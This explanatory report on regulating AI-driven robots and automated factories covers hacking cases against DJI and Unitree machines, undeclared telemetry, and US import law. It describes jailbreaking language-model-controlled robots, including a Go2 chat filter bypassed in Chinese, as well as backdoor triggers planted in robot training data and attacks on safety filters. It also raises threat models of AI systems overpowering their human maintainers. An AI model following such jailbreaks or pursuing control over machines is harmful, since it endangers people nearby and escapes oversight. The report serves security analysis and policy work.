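# Can AI-driven robots and automated factories be regulated against hacking, unauthorised connections and autonomous mass production?

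## What would be regulated, and against which dangers?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts physically. The term covers both welding arms on car production lines and humanoids that greet visitors in shops. For decades engineers programmed robots movement by movement and kept them behind fences, and safety rules dealt mainly with the risk of an arm hitting somebody. Makers now put AI models between the sensors and the motors, so an inspector can no longer work out a machine's behaviour by reading its program. They also connect robots to networks, which lets one company manage thousands of them as a fleet, a group under one control service that usually runs the same software. An automated factory is a plant whose machines make goods with few or no people on the production line.

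### From a spoken command to a moving arm

When a warehouse worker tells a humanoid robot to put a box on a shelf, microphones pick up the words and cameras capture the scene, while other sensors measure the angle of each joint, the tilt of the body and the force on the hands. An AI model on an onboard computer turns these signals into movement. In many recent machines this is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and words and outputs actions. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of AI-driven robots, describes this process as next-token prediction. The model predicts the next fragment of a movement from a sequence that mixes fragments of image and language, much as a chatbot predicts the next fragment of a text.

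The result is a short series of target positions for the shoulder, elbow and fingers. Small motor controllers convert these targets into electric current, compare each joint's position with its target, and correct the difference many times a second. The controllers run on firmware, the low-level software stored in a device to start it and control its hardware.

The robot also has radios, typically Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and sometimes a mobile-phone link. A phone app can use them to send commands, and the robot can use them to report its condition to the maker's cloud service, a set of distant computers. Some designs run part of the AI model there too, so the worker's sentence travels to a data centre and back before the arm moves. Over-the-air updates, which are new software sent through a network, arrive over the same connection and can replace the firmware or the AI model itself. AGIBOT, a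 large Chinese maker of humanoids, has introduced a framework for updating vision-language-action models online across whole fleets, according to The Robot Report. The framework is intended to improve training, but whoever controls such a service can change the behaviour of every robot on it in one step.

Makers can guard these paths with secure boot and remote attestation. Secure boot checks each piece of software at start-up and runs it only if its digital signature is valid. Remote attestation lets a device send a remote verifier a signed report of the software it loaded. Both depend on a root of trust, the hardware and keys that must be trustworthy for every later check to work. Neither controls how the AI model responds to a particular sentence or picture, so a robot that loads exactly the software its maker signed can still carry out a stranger's cleverly worded request.

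### Inside a factory cell

A production line consists of cells. A typical cell holds a robot arm, a machine tool such as a computer-controlled mill, and a programmable logic controller, which is a rugged computer that coordinates the other equipment. The controller repeats a cycle that usually takes milliseconds. It reads its inputs (the part is in the clamp, the door is shut), runs its program and sets its outputs (open the gripper, start the spindle).

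For an order of a hundred brackets, the plant's production software sends the part number and quantity to the cell's controller. The controller signals the arm's control cabinet to run a stored program, and the arm loads a metal blank into the mill. The mill follows its own cutting program and signals when it has finished. The arm then takes the bracket out, and the controller adds one to the count. A separate safety circuit stops the arm if somebody opens the gate.

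None of this needs AI, and most cells work without it. Home of Welding's *China makes AI powered robots core of national strategy*, a reprint of an announcement by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, puts wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots five to ten years away. Outsiders can reach a cell through the laptop from which an engineer loads programs, the vendor's remote maintenance line, or the link to the office network. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, would remove the network routes, but industry is moving towards more connection. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that the federation's trends for the year include the convergence of IT and operational systems across factories and logistics.

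Some manufacturers also want AI to supervise their plants. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Samsung plans full or almost full automation of its factories worldwide by 2030. Humanoid robots would take over tasks on the assembly lines, and AI agents would do the foreman's job, monitoring the machines and adjusting processes in real time. An intruder who gained control of those agents would have a supervisor's authority over the whole plant, whereas compromising a single controller today gives control of only one production cell.

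### Three dangers

Hijacking means that someone other than the owner or an authorised operator takes control of the machine. The intruder may come in through a network or give instructions directly to the AI model. One method, known from chatbots, is jailbreaking, in which an attacker words a request so that the model complies with something it should refuse. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments showing that this also works on commercially available systems, including AI-controlled robot dogs and driving assistants. These were researchers' demonstrations rather than crimes, but Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could use jailbreaking to make a robot detonate explosives or deliberately collide with people. Vision-language-action models add to the risk because a staged scene or a written instruction can lead to a dangerous action that defences built for text alone, or for images alone,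 do not cover.

An unauthorised connection is an exchange of data with a network, server or other machine that the owner or the law has not allowed. In 2025 security researchers reported that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, regularly sent data about its condition to servers in China without notifying its owner. Such a link can do harm even if nobody uses it to steer the robot. Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot carries its sensors to places that fixed cameras and microphones cannot reach, and that bad actors in a government or company could use the data to track people's movements around the clock.

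Autonomous mass production is large-scale production, including of robots themselves, that continues without human approval of each expansion. No known plant does this. The closest real case is robots building robots under human management. A photograph in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) shows machines of the Japanese maker Yaskawa building other robots. Nothing suggests that the machines, rather than Yaskawa's managers, decide how many to build or whether to open another line.

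*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, sets out Davidson and Hadshar's argument that human labour has been the main historical limit on rapid industrial growth. The worry is that if AI and robots could substitute for most skilled workers, automated factories could build more factories and robots could assemble more robots, which they call the industrial explosion. The quantity to watch would be the doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots, or the capacity to make them, to double. A production cap would act directly on the doubling time by legally limiting how many robots firms may make or operate, or how fast the number may grow. The argument depends on a demanding condition, that machines could replace people in repair, supply and construction as well as on the assembly line.

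Each danger can occur without the other two. A stranger can jailbreak a robot by speaking to it, even when all its radios are off. A robot can send data to a forbidden server while doing exactly what its owner wants. A company could deliberately let its factories multiply without any intruder being involved, and with every machine secure, offline and following instructions. The dangers can also compound, since an undeclared link gives a hijacker a way in, and a hijacker who controls an automated factory could change what it makes.

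Regulators would need separate rules for security and production. Tougher security standards would not limit how many robots a lawful owner could build, and a production cap would not make existing robots harder to hijack.

### Who might want the machines

Criminals mostly want money. A stopped production line loses its owner money every hour, which makes it a good target for ransom, and video from inside a home can be used for blackmail. An insider, such as an aggrieved or bribed technician, already has the password, the engineering laptop or the key to the control cabinet, and can reach the machine in person, so an air gap offers little protection.

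Suppliers have the most convenient access because they write the updates and hold the keys that sign them. Secure boot will therefore accept a supplier's malicious software as readily as a repair. A supplier's own motive is probably commercial, such as collecting training data, but a government can pressure a company within its reach. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made humanoids, citing cybersecurity and other national security risks (Chan, 2026, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). Beijing called the measure protectionism. The ban is an origin rule, which admits or bars a product by where it was made or who made it. A security rule would require every product to have stated security properties, whoever made it.

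States may want to spy through robots or disable a rival's factories in a crisis. They may also want autonomous mass production for themselves, above all for weapons, which would give them a reason to exempt their own plants from any limit. Perlo and colleagues also describe a domestic danger, that economic and political power could concentrate among the owners of robots as employers depend less on human workers. They do not rule out an eventual coup that uses the machines.

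The case for counting AI systems among the adversaries is that robots would end their dependence on people. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* observes that physical harm from AI currently happens mostly through people, and that the most dangerous acts need several people to cooperate. It cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that an AI system that overpowered the humans who maintain its hardware would endanger its own survival, unless machines could do the maintenance. The argument leaves open whether any AI system will have hostile aims. Dependence on people is also a weaker barrier than it looks, since, according to the note, some people have already tried to carry out what they took to be an AI system's wishes.

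An AI system's abilities are easier to observe than its aims. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI's latest large language model, Astra, was not built for physical work, but it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when given control of a robotic arm and video from the robot's viewpoint. This suggests that an AI system would not need to be a specialist robot model to use a robot body, although painting a picture is much less demanding than running a production line.

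Defences that stop opportunistic attackers may do little against a capable adversary, meaning an attacker with the skill, money and patience of a state intelligence service, or an AI system of comparable ability.

### How many robots there are, and what they can do

Most of the machines that would be regulated are industrial arms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, including 354,000 (59%) in China and almost 38,500 in the United States, which came second. Workers still far outnumber robots in manufacturing. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, according to the federation, and even South Korea, which has the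 highest ratio, has 1,066. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots for use outside factories in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

Humanoids are far fewer, and nobody knows the exact number. The research firm Omdia, which published its assessment of the makers on 8 January 2026, counted approximately 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to The Robot Report. By July, Chan cited an Omdia figure of around 15,000. A rival firm, IDC, counted about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. On any of these counts, factories installed more than thirty industrial robots for each humanoid shipped.

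Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ more widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. A production cap would need a figure that all parties accept, but the highest of these estimates is more than 50% above the lowest.

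The counts do agree that most humanoids come from China. Chan gives China roughly 85% of the world market. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports an IDC figure of 95% for the first half of 2026. Most of the machines also stay in China. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* estimates that the country received about 75% of the humanoids delivered in 2025. American or European law can therefore keep these robots out of a market, but it applies to few of the factories that make them.

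Today's humanoids can do very little unaided. Counterpoint counted over 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, with most of the recent growth in parks, shops and reception areas, while use in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). In the best-known factory trial, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 humanoid worked for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. It did only that operation, in an area BMW had prepared for it, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with problems. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, which gives these figures, adds that a different part or a changed position is enough to make a humanoid slow down or stop.

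Research laboratories have the same difficulty. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting that advanced robots can perform complex tasks they have encountered in training but are highly likely to fail at others. Durability is also a problem. According to Hindustan Times, building a robot that does a task once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years.

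These weaknesses give little protection against hijacking or unpermitted connections. An intruder can still steer a clumsy robot by remote control, and its cameras still work. But the weaknesses do hinder autonomous mass production, which would need machines to take over the varied repair and troubleshooting that people still do. How long this obstacle will last is disputed. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind, though he has a commercial interest in the forecast. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* gives a more measured reason to expect change, citing a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields. The limit appears to be a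 shortage of data, and each robot put to work can help to supply more.

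## How have real robots been hacked?

Security researchers have taken control of robot dogs, humanoids and household vacuum cleaners, and have made a humanoid hit an obstacle by giving it ordinary tasks. Many of the tests involve robots from Unitree, maker of the G1, partly because universities and hobbyists can afford to buy them and take them apart. The number of recorded flaws in Unitree's robots is therefore weak evidence that they are less secure than its rivals' robots.

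### Access through the maker's servers

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries, including live cameras, microphones and floor plans (Fortune, 2026). Azdoufal told The Verge about the flaw, and it published the first-hand report, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. According to El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة تسمح بالتحكم عن بُعد في روبوتات التنظيف DJI Romo وكاميراتها*, an Arabic account of that report, he drew an accurate plan of a journalist's home after entering only the robot's serial number.

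The fault lay in authorisation, the check on what a logged-in user may see. Each Romo sent its data through a message broker, a server that passes messages between devices and apps. Encryption protected the data in transit, but DroneXL (2026) explains that the broker let anyone who had logged in read the traffic of every device on the network. Sims reports in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that DJI's portable power stations used the same servers, which brought the total above 10,000 devices.

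DJI repaired the main fault on its servers on 8 and 10 February, so owners had nothing to install. DroneXL reported that at least one other weakness was still open on 17 February. Relying on its own records, DJI wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found the problem itself in late January, that most of the activity it saw came from researchers' tests, and that it had no evidence of misuse.

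By the time DJI published its account of the case, the Romo held three security certificates, including one for the European standard on connected consumer devices. Certifying a product evidently gives little assurance about the servers behind it. DJI says it stores the data in the United States, but Sims notes that Azdoufal reached it from Spain, so a rule on where companies keep data would not have stopped him.

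Unitree's Go1 robot dog could be hacked through a remote-access service that its maker had not documented. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the robots were and watch through an online robot's cameras without logging in. An attacker could also take full control of any Go1 whose owner had not changed the factory password. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-2894 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, with advice to owners to disable the service on the robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of attacks on four-legged machines, identifies the service as CloudSail, which kept a standing connection to the manufacturer's servers without the operator's knowledge.

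A company could use the same connection to repair customers' robots remotely or to spy on customers, so finding the service does not show why it was there.

### One key for every robot

A phone app sends the owner's Wi-Fi details to a new Unitree robot over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found two flaws in this set-up process. Every unit used the same encryption key, and the robot's software did not check the text it received, so an attacker could insert a command and the robot would run it, a flaw known as command injection. Together, the flaws let anyone within Bluetooth range gain root access, or unrestricted control of the operating system.

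The researchers published the attack, which they named UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. The vulnerability is catalogued as CVE-2025-35027, and Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 7.3 out of 10, or "high", in its entry *CVE-2025-35027*.

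The shared key turned a flaw in one robot into a flaw in all of them. Anyone who extracts such a key from one robot can use it on every other, and the maker cannot withdraw it without updating them all. Giving each robot its own key would limit an attacker who takes one apart to that machine. This is practical in commercial robots, as Sabouri notes that Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robot dogs separate keys.

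UniPwn could also spread from robot to robot without human help. A hijacked robot could use its own computer and Bluetooth radio to find other Unitree robots nearby and repeat the attack on them. Blocking the robots' internet access would not prevent this if Bluetooth stayed on. The researchers described this kind of spread as possible but did not report an outbreak. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that spread would depend on how owners configure, update and operate their machines. The attack would have more chances to spread in a laboratory or rental company, which may keep a dozen robots in one room, than in a house with only one.

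Unitree acknowledged the problems on 29 September and said that most fixes were complete, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

In 2026 another researcher, Laflamme, bypassed stronger protection on the G1. The robot gave nearby devices its key only in encrypted form, and only Unitree held the private key that could decrypt it. However, Unitree's cloud service decrypted the robot's key for the phone app, and an attacker could make the same request without breaking the encryption. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that the recovered key opened both the Bluetooth link and the channels that set up remote control.

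### What the G1 sends to its maker

The G1's normal software sends unannounced reports to servers in China, with no intruder involved. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a robot in their possession and recorded its outgoing messages for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting and sent a report every 300 seconds. Each report gave the battery state, the body's tilt, the force and temperature at every joint, the computer's load, and a list of running services. If the connection broke, the robot restored it within seconds.

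It is less certain whether the robot also sent out sound or pictures. The summary of the longer technical report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted. The shorter paper describes microphone and camera data moving inside the robot, and software that could send video to a cloud service, but its limited inspection could not confirm surveillance.

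A report of about 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages roughly 0.12 kilobits a second, but the researchers measured traffic to the main server at about 1.03 megabits a second, more than 8,000 times as much. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from a momentary peak or from data that the researchers did not decode.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nonetheless called the G1's security design "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics". They credited it with encrypted configuration files, changing credentials and several layers of defence, and found most of these missing in the rest of the industry. Their comparison table also marks the G1 as free of hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their finding that every unit shares the same fixed keys. If their overall verdict is right, typical commercial robots are easier to break into than the G1.

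The lead author has a commercial interest in raising alarm, because his company, Alias Robotics, develops the AI security tool that the paper recommends as a defence. The team also ran the tool on the G1, where it mapped possible routes into Unitree's servers, but stopped before breaking in.

### Ten flaws in one robot dog

In December 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues at Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong published *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a full examination of the Go2. They intercepted the robot's radio traffic, took apart its phone app, tested its cloud service and probed its circuit boards. They found ten flaws, some of which require far more access to exploit than others.

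| What the attacker needs | Weakness in the Go2 |
|---|---|
| Bluetooth range | The same encryption key in every unit; the same opening message in every session; a Wi-Fi password that outsiders can recover |
| Brief Bluetooth range, then the internet | A cloud service that registers an unclaimed robot to whoever asks first |
| Control of a network the phone uses | An app that accepts any server as genuine |
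| The same Wi-Fi network as the robot | A trivial factory password that owners never have to change |
| A malicious app on the owner's phone | A control channel that accepts commands from any app on the phone |
| A compromised app or a recorded request | A cloud service that lets outsiders cancel the owner's registration |
| A conversation with the robot | Chat safeguards that fail in Chinese |
| A USB cable | Firmware that anyone can copy and replace |

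Huang and colleagues describe all ten flaws as previously undocumented, but Makris and Finisterre had already published the shared key in September. More usefully, Huang and colleagues show how the flaws combine. An attacker can use the shared key to get the Wi-Fi password, use the password to join the robot's network, and then use the factory login to take full control of the robot's computer. This attack doesn't involve the AI model, so making the model safer would not stop it.

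An attack through the USB weakness requires physical access, but its effects last longest. The Go2 did not check that its firmware came from Unitree, so a technician or previous owner could install altered software that runs beneath every other defence, and the owner would have no reliable way to detect it. Secure boot is the standard remedy.

### Factory controllers

In 2017 Davide Quarta and colleagues published a hands-on study of an industrial robot's controller, the computer that turns a stored program into arm movements. They found backdoors in the firmware and ways around the login, which Mayoral-Vilches cites as flaws that no theoretical model would have predicted. An intruder with that access could change the program while the production software went on sending normal orders. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which other researchers demonstrated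 ransomware that made industrial robots move unsafely.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known real attack on industrial machinery, though it targeted uranium centrifuges in Iran rather than robots. It reprogrammed the centrifuges' controllers so that the machines damaged themselves while operators saw normal readings. These were programmable logic controllers, which are also used in robot cells. The attack supports the claim that a well-resourced intruder can sabotage factory equipment, but it does not show how easily criminals could do the same.

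### Misleading the AI model

Sabouri lists RoboPAIR, a jailbreak for robots controlled by language models, as one of the few experiments that apply directly to four-legged robots. Huang and colleagues cite related studies in which carefully written instructions made robots break their safety rules, even though the researchers had no access to the model's internals. An outsider could therefore attempt such an attack using only the robot's normal interface.

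Huang and colleagues ran their own test on the Go2, making inappropriate requests to its chat system in English and Chinese. It refused the English requests but responded to the Chinese ones with insults and unsafe role play. They suggest that different languages pass through different filters. They recorded only speech, but warn that the same weakness could lead to dangerous movement in robots controlled through conversation.

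Researchers have also used altered images and misleading objects to change the output of vision-language-action models. Some have planted hidden triggers in a model's training data, so that the robot behaves normally until the trigger appears and then acts dangerously. A maker could sign and distribute such a model without knowing about the trigger.

### A collision from ordinary requests

The newest of these attacks, from October 2026, works against safety filters without a break-in or a deceptive sentence. These filters are programs that sit between a robot's planning software and its motors. While the robot is clear of obstacles, the filter passes each command on unchanged. When the robot comes too close to something, the filter substitutes the most similar command that satisfies a safety condition.

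Bao and colleagues analysed filters that express danger as a number, the safety index. In a simple case the index is

φ = d_min − d − k·v

where d is the gap between robot and obstacle, d_min is the smallest permitted gap, v is the speed at which the gap is widening (negative when it is closing), and k is a positive constant. A positive φ means danger, and the filter then requires φ to fall at a set rate.

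No single rate works everywhere. If it is too low, a fast arm can hit the obstacle while φ is falling, because braking lowers φ before the gap stops shrinking. If it is too high, the motors cannot produce the required response and the filter has no valid command. The filters also check only the next control step, so they can steer a robot into a position with no safe way out.

An attacker can exploit a robot that serves several people and fits new requests into its schedule. For example, a hospital robot might be carrying medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The attacker looks for an extra request that leaves the robot in a position from which its original task will fail, even though each task is safe on its own.

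In one test, the robot had to move its right arm from below an obstacle to a point on its left. The researchers inserted a stop to the right of the obstacle. On the next movement, the arm travelled too fast for the filter's setting and struck the obstacle, even though the filter had engaged. Raising the required rate prevented the collision, but at still higher settings the attack worked again because the arm could not respond as quickly as the filter required.

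Bao and colleagues found such attacks against all seven filters they tested in simulation. They then tried one randomly chosen attack per filter on a real G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle, and reproduced the failure each time. Their automated search tool succeeded in 65.5% of its simulated trials, against 35.2% for random guessing. That is 1.86 times as many attacks, although they claim in the abstract that it found three times as many.

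Random guessing still found at least one attack in every scenario, so the search takes little skill. But the team chose scenarios they already knew were vulnerable, and they acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common such situations are. They also assumed that the attacker knows the filter's settings, the position of the obstacles and the robot's next task. A member of the public would rarely know all of this, though someone who owned an identical robot and had studied the building might.

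### Demonstrations and real attacks

Almost all publicly known hacks of humanoids have been demonstrations. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey by Surve and colleagues that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids by 2025. The Romo case is harder to classify because Azdoufal meant no harm and reported the flaw, but he did receive data from strangers' machines. According to Sims, DJI said that nearly all of those who used the flaw were researchers, so a few may not have been. El Balad reports that similar security incidents had affected vacuum cleaners from Ecovacs, Dreame and Narwal in earlier years.

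The lack of known attacks on humanoids is only mildly reassuring, because there are few humanoids and most do work that nobody would pay a ransom to restore. Owners might also not notice an intrusion, since the G1 sent even its routine reports without notifying its operator. The research is also limited. Of the roughly 130 publications in Sabouri's survey, only 15 offer peer-reviewed evidence from tests on four-legged robots, and the rest come from neighbouring fields or from vendors and security notices.

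### Which flaws good practice would have prevented

Ordinary security practice would have prevented most of the break-ins at DJI and Unitree. Engineers have long known to give each device its own key, to make owners replace the factory password, and to treat incoming text as data rather than commands. A server should check that the user owns the machine before acting on each request, and an app should check that it is talking to the right server. These measures are standard for other connected products, so a regulator could require them without waiting for new research.

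The flaw behind Laflamme's attack would have been harder to catch with a checklist. The G1 used established encryption and Unitree kept its private key secret, so an inspector who looked at each part separately might have approved them all. Finding the flaw required tracing the key from the robot through the app to the cloud and back.

Securing the G1 against outsiders would not have stopped its reports to China, because its maker designed it to send them. Better encryption would also make it harder for owners to see what the robot sends. The remedy is to disclose the reports, give owners an off switch they can verify, or block the connection.

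Good practice doesn't fully protect against attacks on AI models and safety filters either. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping a robot's conversation separate from the controls that move it, which limits the damage but makes a robot meant to follow spoken instructions much less useful. For safety filters, Bao and colleagues suggest forbidding new requests once a task is scheduled, which reduces flexibility. An emergency stop is not a simple substitute, because a humanoid can fall on somebody when it halts. Bao and colleagues conclude that a full solution needs controllers that can predict whether a safe movement will still be available later, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

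## What does the law already require of connected robots?

By November 2026 the United States had a strict rule on where new mobile robots come from, and the European Union was phasing in rules on how secure they must be. China relied mostly on general cybersecurity law and on voluntary standards for humanoids.

### How the American listing works

Nearly every device that emits radio waves needs an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import, market or sell it in the United States. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC keeps the Covered List, a register of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive a new authorisation, which keeps new models off the market. The FCC cannot change the list on its own initiative and has to carry out the agencies'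 determinations (FCC, 2026).

On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House determined that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose such a risk, and the FCC (2026) added them to the list the next day. The agencies cited American dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that outsiders could spy through the robots or take control of them. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the determination relies on real incidents, including the Bluetooth attack on Unitree's robots and a flaw that exposed thousands of household machines.

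Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) sets out the definition of a robot covered by the listing. A robot is covered only if it meets every part of that definition. It must move on the ground, operate at a distance from its human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It must also contain a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a component that can connect to a network at 200 kilobits a second or more, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation. The software can run on the robot or in the cloud, and the definition expressly includes an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

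Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers can meet this definition. The FCC probably meant to include vacuum cleaners, although Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggested that it may have done so by accident. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* says that the agencies cited leaked camera feeds and floor plans from people's homes as part of their evidence.

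The connection threshold depends on what the hardware can do, regardless of what data the robot actually sends. A robot with only a very slow radio link would not be listed, even though a link a thousand times slower than the threshold could carry the G1's regular status reports to China.

The definition excludes fixed industrial robots, along with road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater craft and medical devices. The listing therefore does not cover welding arms and other stationary machines, which make up most of the world's factory robots, or the controllers that Quarta and colleagues broke into in 2017. On 3 August, K&L Gates thought that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods along set paths through warehouses, might not count either. According to Crowell, the FCC clarified on 20 August that they may, because they still work at a distance from a human operator.

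### When a robot counts as foreign

The listing uses the test of origin in the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. A robot is domestic if a company manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. Every other robot is foreign-produced. Sidley, Crowell and Cleary Trade Watch put the threshold at 75% from 2029. K&L Gates gives 70%, citing the FCC's published Q&A, but Sidley's figure comes from the text of the purchasing regulation.

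Suppose a company in Ohio assembles a warehouse robot from $20,000 worth of parts. It buys $12,000 worth from American suppliers and $8,000 worth from Japan, so the domestic share is 60%. The law treats the robot as foreign-produced, and the company cannot get a new model authorised without special approval. To pass, it would have to shift just over $1,000 of its parts spending to American suppliers. From 2029 it would need more than $15,000 of American parts. The test gives no credit for parts from allies, so the Japanese parts count against the company just as Chinese parts would.

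The test can also admit robots that might worry the agencies. If a Chinese company designed a robot and wrote its software, but a factory in Texas built it with 70% American parts, the robot would count as domestic. Sidley notes that the Department of War asks where a robot's design and software came from only when it reviews an application for special approval, which a domestic robot does not need. Separate restrictions could still apply to a product with ties to a company on the Covered List, such as Huawei.

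### Approvals, old models and updates

A maker of foreign-produced robots can apply to the Department of War for a conditional approval, which takes a model or class of robots off the list. The applicant has to disclose its ownership, structure and suppliers, and submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States. According to Sidley, the company must state in the plan how many people it will hire, how many square feet of factory space it will add and how much it will invest. The company reports on its progress every quarter, and the department can end the approval if the company breaks its promises. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

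The first approval for robots went to the Swedish lawn mower maker Husqvarna on 9 September 2026, and the second went to ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, nine days later. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that neither has an end date. Steptoe's later alert, *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026), reports that five more companies had received approval by 26 October. Four of them are American and one is South Korean, so American firms evidently need the exemption too.

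Each approval records the department's finding that the product poses no unacceptable risk, and ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026) adds that the floor-cleaner maker Matic Robots must also meet updated vetting requirements. However, K&L Gates reads the process as closer to a manufacturing commitment than a technical security audit. A company could hire more people in Colorado without fixing a security flaw such as a shared encryption key.

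Companies may continue to make, import and sell models that the FCC authorised before 28 July 2026, and owners may continue to use them, unless the FCC takes further action. Robots built before that date but not yet authorised do not qualify. The listing does not restrict purchases by the federal government.

Since December 2025, FCC rules have stopped companies from modifying equipment on the Covered List, even if the FCC authorised it earlier. This would have blocked security patches for robots. On the day of the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted the ban until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers.

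The waiver shows why any origin rule is hard to apply to machines already in use. The agencies fear that a foreign maker could take control of its robots, and the update service is the easiest way to do that. But shutting down the service would leave known flaws unpatched. The FCC chose to allow the patches, which was probably right, since the flaws are proven and outsiders can already exploit them.

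Hardware changes remain forbidden. A robot that lacks secure boot may need a different chip to support it, so an old model could keep the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in the Go2. A company can ask for a separate waiver, and Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) notes that the FCC has routinely granted such waivers for routers.

Companies and laboratories can currently import up to 4,000 units of unauthorised equipment for testing. The FCC has proposed to cut this to 40 for equipment on the Covered List, according to Wiley. The lower limit would still let a security laboratory buy a few foreign humanoids and take them apart, but it could prevent a developer from importing a large test fleet.

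### Other American measures

The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule is a narrower model because it concentrates on the parts that receive commands and send data. It bars cars whose communication hardware or automated-driving software has a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, which gives carmakers time to find new suppliers, whereas the robot listing took effect at once. A similar rule for robots would allow the Ohio machine with its Japanese parts and probably block the Texas machine with its Chinese software, the opposite of the FCC's results.

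Since October 2026 the FCC has also been able to refuse equipment because it contains certain chips or other logic-bearing parts from companies on the Covered List. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the FCC used the rule against two unnamed devices with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The FCC also granted Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots.

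On 28 October, President Trump signed Proclamation 11077, which declares imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. It covers parts and components and the fixed factory machines that the FCC left out, but has not yet changed the rules for importing them. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the president ordered negotiations with trading partners and wants a report on them within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027. He could then impose tariffs, quotas or fees.

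The proclamation is based on a Commerce Department investigation, which found that the United States imports most types of robots and makes too few for its own security needs. The investigation also found that equipment from certain foreign entities poses particular security risks because the machines routinely store and process sensitive data, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). Raising the price of these machines with a tariff would not make them safer.

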